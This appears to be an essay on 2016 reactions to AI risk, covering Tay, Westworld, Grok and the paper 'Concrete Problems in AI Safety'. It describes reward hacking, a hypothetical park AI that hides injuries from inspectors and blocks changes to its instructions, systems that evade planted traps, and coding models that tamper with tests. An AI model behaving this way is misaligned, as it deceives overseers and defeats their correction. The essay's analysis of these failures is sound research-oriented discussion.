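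The interpretation of Tay closest to AI safety researchers' concerns is that it learned values its makers did not intend. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who had written about how AI might become dangerous, told TechRepublic that the outcome "was to be expected" because a system that learns from its users will reflect them. Scherer (2016), in *Tay the Racist Chatbot*, explained that designers let systems learn politeness from examples because its rules vary between situations and cultures and change over time, so nobody can write them all down in advance. The examples also contain things the designers don't want, but restricting what the system learns might stop it learning something useful. Scherer considered the problem of unwanted learning minor in a chatbot but serious in a teaching tool or an autonomous weapon.

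This reading holds even if Smerity was right that Tay learned nothing from Twitter users, because the unwanted behaviour would then have come from the training data. "Values" is still too strong a word, because Tay produced sentences that a person with certain values might write but showed no sign of wanting anything to happen. Doing better would be hard. In Popular Science's *Here’s How We Prevent The Next Racist Chatbot*, the AI researcher Mark Riedl proposed training systems on stories and rewarding them for behaving as the protagonists do, on the theory that stories often show a culture at its best. Many popular heroes solve their problems by killing people, so somebody would still have to choose the stories.

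### How far Tay resembles the long-term problem

Tay supports one premise of the argument for long-term risk, that a rich and skilled company can test an AI system, believe it is safe and be badly wrong once the public starts using it. It doesn't matter much that Tay was primitive, because the premise concerns developers more than machines. The failure recurred with much better technology in July 2025, when Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, praised Hitler after an update. In NYU's *Grok controversies raise questions about moderating, regulating AI content*, the computer scientist Julia Stoyanovich compared it with Tay and said the technology was different but the problem was similar. According to 80,000 Hours' *MechaHitler*, xAI was supposed to have a team monitoring Grok around the clock, but nobody noticed the change to its live code.

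Tay did not illustrate the control problem, though, which is the worry that a system could be so good at pursuing a goal that people can't stop it. Tay had neither the goal nor the ability. It made no attempt to stay online, and Microsoft brought it back on 30 March by mistake. The harm also depended heavily on people who set out to cause it, whereas a superintelligence with a slightly wrong goal would be dangerous even if everyone who used it meant well.

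In its apology for Tay's posts, Microsoft wrote that it could not fully predict how people would misuse such systems "without learning from mistakes". That is a reasonable policy for a chatbot, which its makers can switch off and repair, but it fails for the kind of system Bostrom described, where the makers might not get a second attempt.

Neff and Nagy read 1,000 tweets about Tay, each from a different user, and found two broad themes. In one, Tay was a victim, an innocent program that reflected human behavior. In the other, it was a threat, and people mentioned Skynet, the AI that tries to exterminate humanity in the *Terminator* films, and Ultron, the robot villain of the Marvel comics and films. The researchers chose the tweets for their relevance and did not report how many fell under each theme, so the study can't show which view was more common. The Irish Times article *Social media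 teaches Microsoft AI important lesson* criticized plenty of the coverage for presenting Tay as evidence that AI could "kill us all". No publication found so far documents how Reddit users reacted.

### Westworld and the machine that wakes up

The people who mentioned Skynet were using a story to make sense of the news, and about six months later HBO's *Westworld* gave the public another. Guests pay to visit a Wild West park full of androids called hosts, whom they can shoot or rape without consequences and who can't seriously hurt them. Staff repair the damaged hosts, wipe their memories and send them back to live out the same script. Then Robert Ford, the park's co-founder, adds an update that lets traces of old memories return. Dolores, a rancher's daughter, begins to remember years of violence. Maeve, who runs the brothel, discovers that her life is scripted and forces two technicians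 to raise her intelligence. The first season ends with Dolores shooting Ford and the hosts attacking the guests.

*Westworld* is a new version of an old plot in which a machine becomes conscious, goes beyond its programming and turns on its makers. Goode (2018), in *Life, but not as we know it*, traces this plot from Karel Čapek's 1921 play *R.U.R.*, which introduced the word "robot", through *2001: A Space Odyssey* and *The Terminator* to *The Matrix*. Goode places *Westworld* among later works that focus more on power, especially men's power over women, because the series starts from a male fantasy and then criticises it. Goode interprets the stories and does not survey viewers, so the article does not show what Reddit users thought of the series.

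*Westworld* is very effective at making viewers care whether machines could suffer. It can't answer the question, because its hosts are conscious only in that the writers decided they should be. Real machines are harder to judge. A chatbot may write that it is in pain because its training data is full of people saying they are in pain, and a machine that did suffer might have no way to show it.

The series also depicts a machine rebellion. The hosts rebel partly because they remember how people made them suffer and want revenge or freedom. But Ford also wanted the uprising and prepared it, and someone had written Maeve's escape plan into her code. Some of what looks like rebellion is therefore obedience to a person whose intentions the guests did not know.

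### Why the control problem does not need consciousness

The control problem doesn't depend on machines becoming conscious. Suppose the hosts felt nothing, and the park's owners gave a very capable AI the job of maximising the number of guests who return. The AI might hide injuries from safety inspectors, because an inspector could close the park. It might also prevent the staff from changing its instructions, since a system with different instructions would bring back fewer guests. It would do all this without resenting anyone or going beyond its programming, and the fault would lie in what its owners had specified. Hawking made the same point with an engineer who floods an anthill without disliking ants.

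The two kinds of danger call for different precautions. If machines rebelled because people mistreated them, treating them well or building machines that can't feel might prevent it. Neither precaution would help with the park's AI. Proof that a system was unconscious would settle whether people could wrong it, but not whether it was safe. A conscious machine might suffer greatly and never be able to harm anyone.

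Fiction can therefore both help and hinder public debate. Goode argues that knowledge alone doesn't get people to engage with a technical subject, but that "evocative stories" can. That is plausible, and the Skynet tweets show how readily people turn to such stories. But someone who has learned from *The Terminator* or *Westworld* that AI becomes dangerous when it becomes conscious has an easy reason to stop worrying, because computers show no sign of consciousness. Goode notes that journalists use Skynet both to dramatise the threat and to mock people who take it seriously.

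Beliefs about machine consciousness could still affect how people control AI in practice, because people may not want to switch off or alter something they feel sorry for. According to Know Your Meme, fans of the original Tay complained that it had lost its ability to learn and evolve after Microsoft modified it, and some called the changes censorship.

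## Did Concrete Problems make AI safety respectable among machine-learning researchers?

A little over three months before *Westworld* began, six machine-learning researchers published a paper on how AI systems might cause accidents. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) explained five ways this could happen, using the example of an imaginary office-cleaning robot that could do harm without being conscious or wanting revenge. Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Dan Mané worked at Google Brain, Google's in-house AI research team. Their co-authors were Jacob Steinhardt of Stanford, Paul Christiano of Berkeley and John Schulman of OpenAI, whom Futurism lists among the guests at OpenAI's AMA in January 2016.

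"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" appeared on 21 June 2016. It probably made safety easier for machine-learning researchers to approve of, but most of the evidence comes from Amodei himself and very little from Reddit.

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" defines an accident as unintended and harmful behaviour that comes from poor design, and treats deliberate misuse as a separate subject. The trolls' exploitation of Tay would therefore fall outside the definition, though Microsoft's failure to prepare for it might count as poor design.

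### Five ways for a cleaning robot to go wrong

Designers give a machine-learning system an objective function, a formula that scores what it does, and training adjusts the system to raise the score. In reinforcement learning, the system acts, receives rewards and learns which actions earn more of them. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" sorts accidents by what went wrong in this process. The designers may have chosen the wrong objective. They may know the right one but lack the time or money to check the system against it often. Or the objective may be fine, but the system does harm because it is still learning or has learned from unsuitable data.

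Side effects come from a wrong objective. If designers reward a robot only for moving a box across a room, it will probably knock over a vase in its way, because the vase has no effect on the score. The designers could subtract points for broken vases, but they would also have to think of damaged walls, short-circuited sockets and everything else a robot might harm.

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" therefore explores a general penalty for changing the environment. The simplest version measures the distance d(sᵢ, s₀) between the room's present state, sᵢ, and its starting state, s₀. A robot with that penalty would also try to stop people from changing the room. It would be better to compare the room with how it would have looked if the robot had done nothing, but "nothing" is hard to define for a robot that is halfway through carrying a heavy box.

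Another proposal was to limit how much the robot could affect its surroundings, whether or not it actually did. Researchers already had a measure called empowerment, which is roughly how much information an agent's possible actions can carry into its surroundings. But empowerment can miss the size of an effect. A button that cuts the electricity to a million houses counts as a single bit, because the agent can only press it or not.

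Reward hacking also comes from a wrong objective. If the designers reward the robot for seeing no mess, it can close its eyes, and if they reward it for each mess it cleans up, it can make more messes. They might notice that cleaning more uses more bleach and reward the robot for using bleach, but then it can pour the bleach down the drain. Economists know this last failure as Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

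These examples are imaginary, but "Concrete Problems" also cites real ones. An evolutionary algorithm meant to design a circuit that kept time instead produced a radio that picked up regular signals from a nearby computer. Reinforcement-learning systems had won video games by exploiting glitches. Designers could usually find and fix such faults in the simple systems of 2016, but the paper predicts that reward hacking will become more common as systems and their surroundings grow more complex. A reward has to be computed somewhere, for example in a sensor, and a capable enough system could tamper with the sensor. If a person gives the reward, the system has an incentive to coerce or harm that person.

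Concrete Problems offers ten partial remedies and says that a full solution seems very difficult. Designers could cap the reward, which would discourage extreme gambles but not stop the robot from closing its eyes. They could also plant a weakness and watch whether the system exploits it, but a very capable system might detect the trap, avoid it and cheat in some less obvious way.

Scalable oversight, which the paper's abstract calls scalable supervision, concerns an objective that takes too much effort to check. The robot should throw away a sweet wrapper but keep a phone. It could ask its owner about every object, but nobody would buy a robot that interrupted them every two minutes, as Amodei pointed out that August in an interview with the Future of Life Institute, which published it as *Transcript* (Conn, 2016). He added that whether a concert ticket is rubbish depends on whether the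 concert has already happened.

Designers can fall back on easily checked signs of success, such as whether any dirt is visible, but a robot can learn to fake those. Concrete Problems suggested combining these signs with occasional careful evaluations, so that the system learns when to trust each sign. The robot would then gain nothing by hiding a mess under the rug, because the sign would disagree with the careful evaluation, which is the one that counts. The paper also proposed a very simple first experiment, in which researchers would show a system its reward in a random 10% of practice runs and see whether it learned nearly as fast as when it saw the reward in every run.

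Safe exploration is a problem during learning, when the robot has to try unfamiliar actions to find better ones. It should experiment with mopping, but not by putting a wet mop in an electrical socket. Engineers can sometimes program a safeguard by hand, such as a rule that makes a robot helicopter climb whenever it gets too close to the ground. This only works if they can list the dangers beforehand. They could have a person approve risky actions instead, but the robot might take too many of them, or act too fast, for anyone to judge.

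The remaining problem is behaviour when conditions differ from training, which researchers call distributional shift. A robot that learned to clean factories might use harsh chemicals in an office, or wash the office pet with soap. This is dangerous because such systems are often confident when they are wrong. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" mentions a language model that produces offensive text while rating it as harmless, which readers could easily have connected with Tay. In the interview, Amodei gave the example of Google's photo app, which had labelled Black people as gorillas. He blamed both the classifier and training data that consisted largely of white people.

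Statisticians have a partial remedy. Let p₀(x) be how often an input x occurs in training and p\*(x) how often it occurs in use. If the right response to each input is the same in both settings, designers can weight each training example by p\*(x)/p₀(x), so that an input three times as common in the office as in the factory counts three times as much. The method works badly when inputs common in the office were rare in the factory, because a few examples then get enormous weights. The right response may also differ between settings, as when a stain that needs solvent in a factory needs soap and water in an office. Designers can't discover this without knowing the right responses for the office, so the system may fail without warning.

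### Why the paper kept its distance from superintelligence

The authors openly wanted to change how people discussed AI safety. Olah (2016) announced the paper on Google's research blog in *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion*, which called most earlier discussion "very hypothetical and speculative". *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* argues that people can discuss accidents without invoking superintelligence, and that invoking it can make the discussion less precise. It places MIRI and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute in a "futurist community" and describes MIRI's work as more philosophical than its own.

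The two camps were closer than this suggests, and several ideas in *Concrete Problems* came from people whose way of presenting the subject it avoided. *Concrete Problems* credits MIRI with studying wireheading, an extreme form of reward hacking in which a system takes control of its own reward, and cites Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. A Future of Life Institute grant paid for part of Christiano's work. Amodei and Steinhardt were scientific advisers to Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, according to its *A conversation with Chris Olah, Dario Amodei, and Jacob Steinhardt* (2015).

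Two of the paper's authors described its time scale differently. Olah called the five problems "long-term research questions" that were minor issues for now, while Amodei told an interviewer that the paper focused on shorter-term issues. Both descriptions are fair, because a cleaning robot that hides dirt is a present-day engineering fault, and a superintelligence that deceives its overseers might be the same fault in a far more capable system. A researcher could therefore work on reward hacking without taking any position on human extinction.

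By the summer of 2016, Ariel Conn, who hosted the Amodei interview, had watched four White House symposia on AI. Conn noticed how often researchers insisted on discussing only short-term issues and refused to discuss superintelligence at all. But when the same people described their research, they brought up control, transparency and bias, which Conn thought would matter for advanced AI too. This is one listener's impression, and Conn worked for an organisation that wanted long-term risk taken seriously, so it can't show how many researchers felt this way. It is consistent with Ng's comparison of the subject to overpopulation on Mars, which Conn also brought up.

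Amodei told Conn that the reaction to the paper had been "extremely positive", more than he had expected. Journalists had presented the authors as serious engineers, without mentioning the Terminator. Oren Etzioni, an AI researcher who had publicly argued against long-term fears, had told a reporter, "These are the right people asking the right questions." Amodei thought critics like Etzioni had mainly objected to vagueness because they couldn't see how anyone would work on the problem, and the paper gave them problems they could work on. People worried about long-term risk had also liked it.

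Amodei was describing his own paper's reception to a sympathetic host two months after it came out. Etzioni's remark is better evidence because he was a known critic, but he was praising questions about present-day systems and did not say he had changed his mind about superintelligence. Seth Baum, a risk researcher who took part in the interview, suspected that indifference was a bigger obstacle than opposition. When he raised social issues as an engineer, his colleagues listened politely and told him to get back to work. Amodei had heard researchers say that safety was someone else's job. He did not much mind as long as enough others worked on it, though he thought too few had been doing so a year earlier.

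### Did it leave out the hardest questions?

The choice to study only what people could test had a drawback. If smarter-than-human systems fail in ways that weaker ones don't, experiments with cleaning robots might miss the failures that matter most. MIRI (2016) described its own research that October as an attempt to understand smarter-than-human systems formally, so that researchers would be better placed to design safe ones.

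Amodei's preferred method was to guess at a fault, test for it, adjust the system and test again. This depends on the fault appearing while people can still repair the system, and Bostrom feared that with a superintelligence it might not. *Concrete Problems* comes close to the same worry when it says that a capable system could recognise a planted weakness, since a system that can do that might behave well in every test. But it does not develop the point or estimate how likely a catastrophe is, saying only that the risk of larger accidents is harder to gauge.

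Amodei called his disagreement with the long-term camp "tactical". He was glad someone was thinking about extreme scenarios, and he believed Bostrom's scenarios were what the paper's problems would become in a system more powerful than people. This seems right about the problems, since a robot that hides a mess differs mostly in ability from a system that manipulates the person who rewards it. It is less convincing about the solutions, because a safeguard that works on a robot too simple to understand it may be useless against a system that does understand it. The paper made a stronger case that the difficulties were real than that early fixes would carry over to more powerful systems.

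Ian Goodfellow, a researcher at OpenAI, expressed a view similar to Amodei's in an interview published as *Transcript* (Conn, 2017). He studied how people can fool image-recognition systems, for instance by wearing oddly coloured glasses, and valued this work partly as a "concrete path" towards hard control problems that he expected to grow. But when asked what worried him most, he named unemployment. Evidently an expert could consider the control problem a proper research subject without thinking it the greatest danger of AI.

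On LessWrong, the thread *[LINK] Concrete problems in AI safety* drew only a few comments. One user liked that the robot's failures did not come from a Terminator film and thought some people might therefore discuss them more seriously. The other commenters soon turned to discussing whether anyone could keep an AGI safely inside a sealed computer.

### What r/MachineLearning users asked Google Brain

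Seven weeks after the paper appeared, r/MachineLearning users had a good opportunity to ask the Google Brain team about it. Search Engine Roundtable's *The Google Brain Team To Answer Questions On Machine Learning Tomorrow* (2016) announced an AMA with the team for 11 August and said the thread was already collecting questions. That thread became the forum's top post of the year, according to the list on TechFeed.

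Two published accounts give some idea of what was discussed, and neither mentions a question about safety. Tom's Hardware's *Google Brain AMA* reports answers about the team's backgrounds, its relationship with DeepMind, quantum computing, healthcare and privacy. Many users wanted to know why Google had two machine-learning teams. Of these subjects, only privacy concerned a possible harm from AI, and *Concrete Problems* lists it as a related issue, not as a kind of accident.

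The blog post *Quick facts on the Google Brain AMA* is based on comments collected and counted with software. About 40 questions, or 5% of the total, were about the education needed for a career in the field, which implies roughly 800 questions. Jeff Dean answered the most questions. The answer with the most votes explained the origin of dropout, a technique that switches off random parts of a neural network during training. The person who wrote it got part of the idea at a bank, after guessing that the bank kept moving its tellers around to stop them from conspiring to commit fraud.

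Someone probably asked about safety among the roughly 800 questions, especially as Olah seems to have taken part. The blogger says he was the one team member without a university degree, and Tom's Hardware reports that one of the guests said he didn't have one. But no published account reproduces a question about safety or records who answered it and how. The surviving evidence shows that users upvoted a good technical story and that many wanted careers in machine learning, but not what they thought about long-term risk.

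The forum's monthly rankings don't help either. KDnuggets' *Top /r/MachineLearning Posts, September* (2016) lists a cartoon about linear regression first, with 602 votes, followed by a set of images from Google, a Canadian research grant, a speech generator from DeepMind and two posts about learning the subject. KDnuggets' headlines for June, July and August don't mention the paper, nor does the headline of its *Top /r/MachineLearning Posts, October* (2016). But the lists are short. A post needed 316 votes to come sixth in September, so a thread about the paper could have had hundreds of votes and still been left out. The paper also had only nine days to collect votes in June.

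We have found no published account of the paper's thread in r/MachineLearning or of any discussion of it in r/ControlProblem, so we don't know whether users of either forum welcomed it, mocked it or barely noticed it.

### How much one paper could change

Safety was already becoming more acceptable when Concrete Problems in AI Safety came out. The paper reports that 8,600 people had signed a 2015 open letter calling for research on making AI beneficial, and researchers had studied safe exploration for years. Amodei found that much of the relevant work was scattered across largely unrelated papers. Concrete Problems collected this work and set an agenda, which is useful to people who are already interested.

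The authors' employers must also have helped. Amodei remembered headlines about Google taking a practical approach to AI concerns, and the same arguments from an unknown non-profit would probably have received less attention. After he moved to OpenAI that summer, a number of people told him they wanted to work on these topics. This suggests that the paper, or the jobs that followed, attracted some newcomers. It does not show that sceptics had become worried about superintelligence, and the paper's arguments were deliberately framed so that they did not have to be.

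A working example of the problem may have been more persuasive than an imaginary robot. OpenAI published one in December 2016, in *Faulty Reward Functions in the Wild* by Jack Clark and Amodei. They had trained a system to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners, which gives points for hitting targets along the course. The system found a lagoon where it could circle and repeatedly hit the same targets as they reappeared. It scored higher than human players without finishing the race.

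Concrete Problems predicted that reward hacking would spread to more complex systems, and the prediction has held up well. Developers have since caught AI coding models tampering with the tests meant to check their work, so that faulty programs appear to pass.
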